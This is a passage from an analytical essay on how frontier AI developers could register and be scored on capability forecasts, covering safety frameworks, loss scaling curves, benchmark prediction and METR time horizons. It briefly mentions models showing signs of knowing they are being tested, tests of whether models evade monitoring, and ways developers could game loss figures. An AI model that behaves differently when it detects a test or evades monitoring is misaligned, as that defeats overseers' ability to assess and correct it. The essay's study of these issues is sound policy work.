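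OpenAI's tiers would be hard to score even if they had dates. The company decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment" of the test results and other evidence. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. A scorer would need to know in advance whether such precautionary decisions count. The same question made Amodei's remark about AI Safety Level 3 hard to grade.

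xAI, which makes the Grok models, is less specific. In the framework that took effect on June 30, xAI (2026) includes "forecasting of general trends" in its list of ways to gather information about risks, a phrase that also appears in the EU code. It writes that it reviews the risk tiers for each category of risk, but it defines no tiers and gives no dates.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains an implicit short-range forecast. Google sets alert thresholds for its Critical Capability Levels to show when a model might reach a level before the next full assessment. If a model stays below the threshold, Google is in effect predicting that it will not reach the level before that assessment.

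Google could count how often these predictions fail. A model might reach a level without having triggered an alert, or trigger one while still far from the level, in which case Google may adjust the threshold. But Google does not publish the thresholds in the framework or give a date for reaching any level. It also says it may choose specific safeguards only once a model reaches a level, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. With a dated forecast, Google and others would know how long they had to prepare, even if Google still couldn't anticipate which safeguards would be appropriate.

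Anthropic comes closest to a public, dated capability forecast. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It has in mind fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. For now it tests only for the automation of AI research, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines this threshold in some detail. Anthropic will consider it met in either of these cases:

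- its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five;
- AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

This target is much clearer than "powerful AI" in Anthropic's submission to the White House, but the forecast has the same weakness. "Plausible" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance, and "as soon as" sets no latest date, so Anthropic would not have been wrong if the threshold were still unmet in 2030. The company would also decide whether its own models had met the threshold, and it says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will settle such questions.

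Anthropic expects to have met most of the goals in its safety roadmap by the time its systems can automate research, including centralised records of its critical AI development work, due by January 1, 2027. But its target for a broad set of security improvements is July 1, 2027, which could be too late if its models reach the threshold early that year.

The roadmap already works much like a forecast registry, but for safety goals. Each goal has a target date, and Anthropic reports whether it met the goal and keeps an archive of earlier ones. In April 2026 it reported that it had completed two goals. In May it moved the deadline for one phase of its security research from May 15 to September 30, explaining that it had shifted resources to more urgent work. Anyone can see the original date and judge the explanation. Anthropic could use the same page for capability forecasts with probabilities.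 Its other main publications under the policy, the Risk Reports, describe how safe its models are when the reports are published. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond the policy, and any estimates for the AI Office would belong there.

### US state laws

US state laws do not appear to require capability forecasts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster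 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These requirements all concern existing models or the procedures for managing them. One likely reason is that legislators built on the companies' own frameworks, as GovAI points out about California and New York, and those frameworks focus on what a company will do when a model reaches a threshold. A legislature could require frameworks to include a forecast without changing much else, and in Illinois an outsider could check the forecast during the annual audit.

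### Pooling forecasts without naming companies

The companies that signed the EU code meet the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to carry it out. On March 27, 2026, the taskforce's members discussed answering forecasting questions twice a year and publishing only an anonymised aggregate for the whole industry.

The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision since. The Taskforce next met on July 17. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the safety discussion covered how companies monitor models after release and when a competitor's unsafe release might justify a company going further itself. It does not list forecasting among the topics.

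An anonymous aggregate can't give any company a track record. Suppose the AI Office asks five companies how likely it is that some model will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided within a year. They answer 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, and the AI Office publishes the average, 50%. It would have published the same figure if all five had answered 50%. If such a model then appears, the public can't credit the company that said 90% or fault the one that said 10%. Reputation is the only sanction in the registration scheme, so hiding the names would remove that sanction and give companies less reason to take care over their answers.

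The average also means little unless every company answers the same question, and under the current measure each company forecasts its own tiers. Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves replacing its entire research staff at up to five times the cost. Google has a level for models that can automate any of its teams working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost as people. An average of the two companies' expected dates would describe neither event. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, complains more broadly that the AI Office is enforcing rules using definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. A shared questionnaire would help with this because every company would answer the same question.

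The aggregate would still be useful as a warning. A government preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks needs to know when any company's model might make them possible, but it doesn't need to know which company expects it. If the average rose from 20% to 50% in six months, the government would have a reason to prepare faster. After several rounds, anyone could also check whether developers as a group tend to expect new capabilities too early or too late, and adjust for it. Companies might answer more frankly if rivals and investors couldn't trace the answers to them, but this is harder to ensure in a small group. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In the example, the company that answered 90% could work out that the other four averaged 40%.

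If the AI Office kept the named answers from the survey, it could score each company privately and use the results to decide whose estimates to trust. It could also publish the companies' scores once the outcomes were known, without revealing what any of them had forecast.

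## Predicting loss and benchmark scores from smaller models

A forecasting rule is useful only if developers can forecast something that matters. The quantities they could register most easily are a planned model's loss and its benchmark scores. Developers can predict the loss well from smaller models if they keep their training methods the same, but they can predict the scores much less reliably.

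### Extending a loss curve

Developers commonly use this formula for the way loss depends on training compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the number of operations in the training run. The developer estimates a, b and c from small models. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Some loss would remain because even a perfect model could not always tell which of several reasonable words comes next.

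Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations and measures losses of 1.600, 1.394 and 1.231. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.206 and the second lowered it by 0.163, about 79% as much. Under the formula, each tenfold increase multiplies the gap between the loss and c by 10^b, so b is about −0.1. If C is in units of 10^20 operations, the curve through the three points is L = C^−0.1 + 0.6. For a planned model trained with 10^25 operations, C is 100,000 and 100,000^−0.1 is 0.316, so the developer would forecast a loss of about 0.916.

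The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third model's loss had been 1.236, only 0.005 higher, the same calculation would have given about 0.95. That difference of 0.03 is about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761, and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released by November, with a loss of 0.732. Both figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the two companies' loss data. Developers reduce this sensitivity by fitting the curve to many more than three models.

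They also have to assume that the large model will have the same kind of data and design as the small ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much changes in either can matter. They trained small models on different combinations of the published model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. At that size, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. A developer that improved its data after running its small models would therefore beat its forecast, and a simple accuracy score would penalise it for the improvement.

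Something similar may explain the faster fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, OpenAI could see the drop coming, but the next such change may be harder to foresee. Pachocki thinks research on pretraining methods could produce many breakthroughs in quick succession as early as 2027, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. Any curve fitted before such a breakthrough would overestimate the loss after it.

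### From loss to a benchmark score

Researchers often forecast a benchmark score in two steps, as Meta did for Llama 3. They predict the large model's loss on the correct answers, then convert that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

For a multiple-choice test with four options, the second curve might be:

accuracy = 25% + 70% / (1 + e^(10(L − 0.9)))

A model that guesses scores 25%, and the best possible score is 95% because some questions are faulty. If the developer predicts a loss of 0.80 on the right answers, it will forecast a score of 76%. If the true loss is 0.85, the model will score 69%, and if it is 0.75, the model will score 82%. An error of 0.05 in the predicted loss therefore produces an error of six or seven points in the forecast score.

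The curve is flat at both ends. At a loss of 1.5, the model scores 25.2%, barely better than guessing. A developer whose small models all score at that level can't tell from their accuracy where the rise will begin, so it must fit the curve to larger models. At the other end, at a loss of 0.40, an error of 0.05 changes the score by less than half a point. Forecasts are very accurate there, but they provide little information about the model.

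Popular benchmarks reach that upper end within a few years. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, the best-known case, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Around 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. Scores have also neared the maximum on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, where Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* puts all leading models between 91% and 95%. Anyone could now forecast a score in that range for a new leading model and probably be right.

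In the middle of the curve, the two-step method can work well. Bhagia, Liu, Wettig and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a series of small models with about 1% of the compute used for two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, they predicted the accuracy of both targets to within two percentage points. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points. Predictions tended to be less accurate on benchmarks where scores fluctuated more during training.

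Schaeffer, Schoelkopf, Miranda and colleagues (2024) found one cause of such errors in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each stage of the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score. The relationship between training compute and the calculated values weakened over these stages, mainly because a score depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one.

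Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% on each of two multiple-choice questions. On the first, the three wrong options get 5% each and the rest goes to text that isn't among the options, so the model picks the right answer. On the second, one wrong option gets 35%, so the model picks that instead. The loss on the right answer is 1.20 in both cases, but the model gets only one question right. To forecast its accuracy, a developer would also need to predict the probability of each wrong option, which fluctuates as models grow.

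### How often scores follow a regular trend

Averaging over many tasks smooths out some of this noise. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis, Shankar and colleagues trained 104 models and predicted the average error rate of much larger ones from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. But they averaged over only 17 of the 46 tasks they had tested, all ones on which a small model had already done clearly better than guessing.

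Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed that data task by task in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that only 39% of the 46 tasks improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, performance jumped suddenly, worsened with scale, varied too much to show a pattern or showed no trend. Small changes to an experiment could also alter the result. For example, researchers comparing two training datasets could reach opposite conclusions depending on which text they used to measure loss.

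Since 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) looked smooth, a developer would have many favourable examples to choose from. The 39% figure doesn't predict how often developers would succeed, because the models were small and companies have far more data on their own models.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani, Busbridge and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. It fits a curve directly from training compute to the logarithm of accuracy. On several popular benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, this extrapolated better than the two-step method of predicting loss first, in which an error in the predicted loss carries over into the score. In its simplest form, the direct method requires a fixed ratio of training data to model size. A developer can keep this ratio fixed in its own experiments, but an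 outsider comparing models from different companies usually can't.

### A forecast for 2026 that has come due

All these studies used models that answer questions directly. Companies increasingly sell agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to forecast agents' scores. They compared six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to earlier models and testing it on later ones. They then chose one that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, and its benchmark score from that rating. The rating comes from a public website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

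One of their forecasts was for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real bugs in open-source software. They predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems, and that agents with little elicitation would solve 54%.

The best agents scored about 6 points lower than forecast. The highest published score at the turn of the year was the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast for simple agents was about 20 points too low, since the benchmark's own leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.5 at about 74% with a deliberately minimal agent that gives a model little more than a command line. Models had become good enough to manage without much of the specialised software that earlier agents needed.

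The forecasters had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the growing use of computing power at the time of answering. Its forecast for the best agents was instead too optimistic, but only by a short time. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 93.9%, according to Mentat. The forecast was respectable for a method that used only public information to forecast almost a year ahead. A developer that knows its own plans should be able to do at least as well.

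### Training and computing power after pretraining

A forecast based only on pretraining leaves out the effects of later training and of the software that gives the model tools and manages its work.

Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 show how much that can matter. He compared pretraining loss with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives these values:

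| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text and in different units, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o, but OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length before answering. A correct forecast of o3's loss would have given little reason to expect it to score 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

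This shift also broke trends in the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Extending the earlier trend from that date would have predicted only about half of the gain over the next two years. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began falling several times as fast, but the index did not speed up to the same extent, according to 机器之心's report on METR's analysis.

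Developers may be able to forecast the effects of reinforcement learning separately. Khatri, Madaan, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study this for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. In their largest run, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 hours and closely predicted performance at 100,000 hours. But they extended the curve by only a factor of two, compared with several thousand for Llama 3, and tested the model on problems similar to those it had trained on. Performance also levelled off at different heights under different training recipes, so a curve fitted to one recipe is of little use for predicting another's results.

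Testers can raise scores further without training the model. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. In practice, attempts are rarely independent and someone must be able to recognise a correct answer, so the gain is usually smaller. Longer reasoning, web search and the ability to run code can also help. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to cover repeated attempts, which is feasible when the tester fixes the number in advance. It is harder for a developer to forecast what customers will achieve with tools that don't yet exist.

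### The dispute over perplexity

In his November 2026 article, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay above each limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of a milestone, quoted by Davidmanheim, is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki argues that loss can reflect a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmark scores do. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning. According to 杨, Pachocki matched past levels of loss to abilities: about 0.99 to fluent conversation, 0.91 to effective step-by-step reasoning, below 0.8 to major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics,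 and about 0.76 to solving long-standing open problems.

He drew up this list after the abilities had appeared, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them from the loss. It also depends on the unknown constant c. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the loss that better training could still eliminate if the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's text is 0.60, but only a twentieth if it is 0.30. 杨 reports that Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows this minimum and that a small improvement close to it could bring a large gain in ability.

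Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit, mainly because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), he writes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

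This objection applies equally to a registry. A developer could forecast its loss perfectly for years and build an excellent track record without telling the public much about its models. Even among Anthropic's recent models, loss and the capability index move together only loosely. Loss fell by 0.002 between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the index rose by 4.7 points. Loss fell six times as much, by 0.012, between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026, but the index rose by only 6.9 points.

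Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. They could change how they reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) near the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or leave the test text in a format the model has rarely seen. None of this need harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. Making a model look weaker on a broad set of benchmarks would be harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman raised the same concern about pretraining loss, while Davidmanheim thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

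Developers would want to report a high loss under a limit, but a loss that matches their forecast under a registry. They could use the same adjustments for either purpose. The incentive would be weaker under a registry, because a missed forecast would only do some harm to a company's reputation, while a limit could stop it from building its next model. An outsider with access to the training run could look for such adjustments. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.

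Kaplan's remaining objection is that if limits stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would apply more intensive reinforcement learning to smaller models, which might be less safe. Anthropic tested four models that had gone through later training in the same period, and the largest, Fable 5.2, had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, 2.67 compared with 3.19 for the smallest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of knowing that it was being tested. Registering loss forecasts would not push companies towards smaller models in this way, because it would not restrict pretraining.

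Losses are also hard to compare across companies, because loss is usually averaged per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 180. A company that splits the passage into 200 tokens will report a loss of 0.90, while one that splits it into 300 will report 0.60. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives 0.18 for both. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, and several OpenAI employees replied that correcting for this would not be difficult.

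The correction may matter even within one company's record. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published curve may not account for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test text. A developer submitting forecasts to a registry could avoid most of these problems by specifying the test text and the unit of measurement before training. Readers could then compare its forecasts with its own results, even if they could not compare them with another company's.

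Kaplan would track a broad capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, while keeping loss as an early warning. This set of measures is close to what a registry would need, but developers have published much less evidence about how well they can predict the first three than about how well they can predict loss.

### Whether the public record can test forecasts

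To check a developer's scaling forecast, outsiders would first need to know its training compute. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka (2026) wrote in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that he would still like to see loss plotted against compute. Anthropic has disclosed only a rough bound. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, often far less, and that outsiders tend to overestimate how much was used. Kaplan attributes these overestimates to fast progress in training methods, which has made total compute a much poorer guide to capability than loss is.

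In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an August 2026 audit of 62 AI systems, Fabricio Costa wanted to relate training compute to METR's time horizons, but only seven systems had public figures for both. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in his sample. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had compute estimates, but none had a METR time horizon. Companies that keep their weights private tend to keep their compute private too, so an analyst can't treat the missing figures as random.

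Costa also tested whether scores remained comparable when a benchmark changed, using seven systems with results on both versions of METR's time-horizon test. On average, a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If a developer had correctly forecast an eightfold increase on the old version, its model would have shown about a twelvefold increase on the new one, and a scorer who overlooked the change would have marked the forecast wrong.

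Even this correction is uncertain, because so few systems were tested on both versions. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that doublings had kept their size. Six systems were tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and the slope was close to 1 on one mathematical scale and almost 2 on another. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in slope would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. A registry's organisers could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the original version of each benchmark available until every forecast about it has come due.

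The record also depends heavily on METR. Of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit, 52 came from its time-horizon programme. A hidden flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52, and there are few other series that could reveal it. Costa doesn't criticise METR for this, and notes that its openness about its limitations made the audit possible. He also warns that his sample is a selection of important systems, so the percentages don't describe the whole industry.

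Costa recommends that forecasters specify, for each forecast, the exact quantity, benchmark version, model, tools, judge and computing budget for answering. They should also explain the data behind the trend, allow for measurements that share a source, and set out in advance how they will test the method on past results. Developers could meet most of these requirements now because their private records, as Costa acknowledges, may be much more complete than the public one.

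### What is both predictable and informative

Loss is the most predictable of these quantities, but in a registry it would be useful mainly as a warning. If a model finishes pretraining with a much lower loss than its developer forecast, the developer has a reason to test it more carefully before starting reinforcement learning. A loss that matches the forecast would be weaker evidence of safety, since later training could still make the model much more capable.

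A broad average of benchmark scores is closer to what governments and customers want to know, and it should be less erratic than most single scores. But a developer that forecasts this average before pretraining must also guess how well its reinforcement learning will go. A forecast registered after pretraining should be more accurate, because the developer could first measure the loss and run small trials of the later training, but it would give others less time to prepare. gw reports outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, so waiting would shorten the warning by roughly that much.

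## Forecasting dangerous-capability levels and the length of tasks AI can do

Forecasts of dangerous-capability levels matter most for safety, but they are the hardest to score. No single test shows that a model could help someone build a weapon, so the developer weighs several kinds of evidence and decides for itself whether the model has reached a given level. Forecasts of time horizons, the length of tasks AI can do, are easier to score because METR, an outside body, measures time horizons for models from many companies. But its measurements are roughest for the most capable models.

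### How a developer decides that a model has reached a level

A developer can't directly test whether its model would help someone carry out a biological attack. It starts with proxy tests, which are safe tasks that require some of the same skills, such as answering questions about laboratory procedures or hacking into a practice network. If the model does well, the developer may ask biologists or security specialists to spend days probing it. It may also run a trial in which some novices plan a task with the model's help and others use only the internet. Researchers call the difference between the two groups' results uplift.

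*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that works in stages. The company starts with benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. A "deeper capability assessment" then rates the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the risk is high if the model gives "a meaningful uplift" to an expert trying to develop and deliver a new threat. The definition does not quantify "meaningful". The company prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while assessment methods are still developing.

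Even a careful trial may not settle whether a model has reached the dangerous level. Suppose that novices with the model get 45% of the steps in a plan right, novices without it get 30%, and each group has 20 people. With so few people, the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 15 percentage points. Even if the developer knew the exact effect, it would not know how much a better plan on paper helps in a real laboratory. A cautious developer may conclude that it cannot rule out the dangerous level and switch on the safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

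The outcome also depends on elicitation, as benchmark scores do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A developer that had tested only without such a prompt would have wrongly concluded that its model lacked the ability.

"Cannot rule it out" is a sensible basis for a safety decision, but it makes a forecast hard to score. If a developer had registered a 20% chance that the model would reach the level, the forecast would score well if the model fell short and poorly if it didn't, and the developer's conclusion allows for either. The developer could also protect its record by ruling that the model was below the level, as it had forecast, and leaving the stronger safeguards off. Scoring developers on their own rulings would therefore give them a reason, even if a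 weak one, to make a dangerous mistake.

### Separating the forecast from the ruling

A registry could avoid this by scoring forecasts about named proxy tests with fixed cut-offs. For example, a developer might register a 30% chance that its next model will solve at least half of a specified set of hacking challenges, using stated tools and five attempts per challenge. The developer could still apply safeguards whatever the result, without affecting its score.

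The drawback is that a model could pass the test without being dangerous, or be dangerous in a way that the test misses. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A company that follows the 70% rule might stop using a benchmark before a forecast about it came due, so the entry would have to require the company to run the old test anyway.

The other remedy is an outside judge, and a recent attempt at this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic's own threshold for automated research depends partly on this. METR's study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

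Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing this evidence could accelerate other AI developers. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and to say whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

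Such a ruling would be enough to score a forecast, because scoring requires only an answer from someone other than the forecaster. Readers would have to trust the judge, since they couldn't check the evidence themselves. The registry entry would have to name the judge in advance and state what happens if the judge can't decide.

A panel of experts could vote on the outcome instead, but the forecast would then need careful wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of an expert panel how they thought the panel would later describe the pace of AI progress. It first reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities, then corrected its report after readers objected. The share of a panel expected to vote "yes" can differ widely from the probability that "yes" wins a majority. For example, someone who is sure that 30% will vote "yes" thinks there is almost no chance of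 a majority.

### Turning benchmark results into estimates of risk

Proxy tests would be more useful if people knew how much danger each score implied. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried to estimate this for one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, criminals have already tricked someone at a large company into letting them in, and need to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

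The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human team solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from an AI model that could reliably solve that task but no harder one. They discussed their estimates in small groups and then revised them.

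The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. These figures come from very few experts, who disagreed widely. Seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two participants who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

A reader could use such a mapping to convert a benchmark forecast into a rough forecast of risk. Suppose a developer gives a 40% chance that its next model will solve the hardest tasks and a 60% chance that it will do no better than the earlier models. Using the midpoints of the experts' ranges, the reader would estimate the criminals' chance of success at this step as 0.4 × 52.5% + 0.6 × 32.5%, or about 40%. This estimate assumes that the criminals can get past the model's safeguards, as the experts were told to assume.

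*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) presents a fuller version of the method, which estimates tens of quantities in each attack scenario, separately for five levels of capability. Such estimates would help governments decide which benchmark forecasts deserve attention. They would be a poor basis for scoring developers, because nobody observes how many criminals attempt such an attack or how many of them would have succeeded without AI.

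### How METR measures time horizons

METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the original set of 170. One of the easiest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out a particular type of file from a list of four. Another, which takes eight hours, is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure and fits a curve for each model:

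p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and β is 0.86, the model should succeed 80% of the time on 2-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 50-hour tasks.

A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take 10 hours for a person who knows the field but is new to the project, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An experienced employee might do the same work much faster. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works unattended for 10 hours.

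In the original study, time horizons had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. By November 2026, the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At the new rate, horizons grow about 10-fold in a year, compared with about 3.4-fold at the old rate, so a developer that had extended the old trend would have badly underestimated recent growth.

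METR also tested models on work that requires more judgement, and they did less well. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers graded new AI evaluations designed by the models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time-horizon forecast therefore covers only part of what a model would need to replace researchers.

### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

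METR needs tasks that the best models often fail, and these are slow and expensive to produce. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If one developer had forecast 8 hours for that model and another 50, nobody could have said with confidence which was closer.

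METR (2026) tested how much its Opus 4.6 estimate depended on its own choices. When it left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate fell from 12 hours to about 7. The company told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that a few of them happened to suit the model. The estimate also fell, to 9 hours, when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This happened because the model's unexpected failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which pushed its 50% point towards longer tasks.

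The times humans take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. For tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions, METR relies on researchers' estimates, and it calculates that only 80% of these are within a factor of four of the true time. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the best models' time horizons by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

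The growth rate is much more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is more reliable, according to Kwa and colleagues, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises the results of all models together.

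Developers could therefore forecast a ratio. An entry might give a 70% chance that the next model's horizon will be between two and four times the current model's, measured on the same tasks. If the tasks were easy for AI, both horizons would be too long, and much of the error would cancel in the ratio.

However, the same proportional increase in task length is harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models are now well past the 2-to-30-minute range, but small or specialised models might not be.

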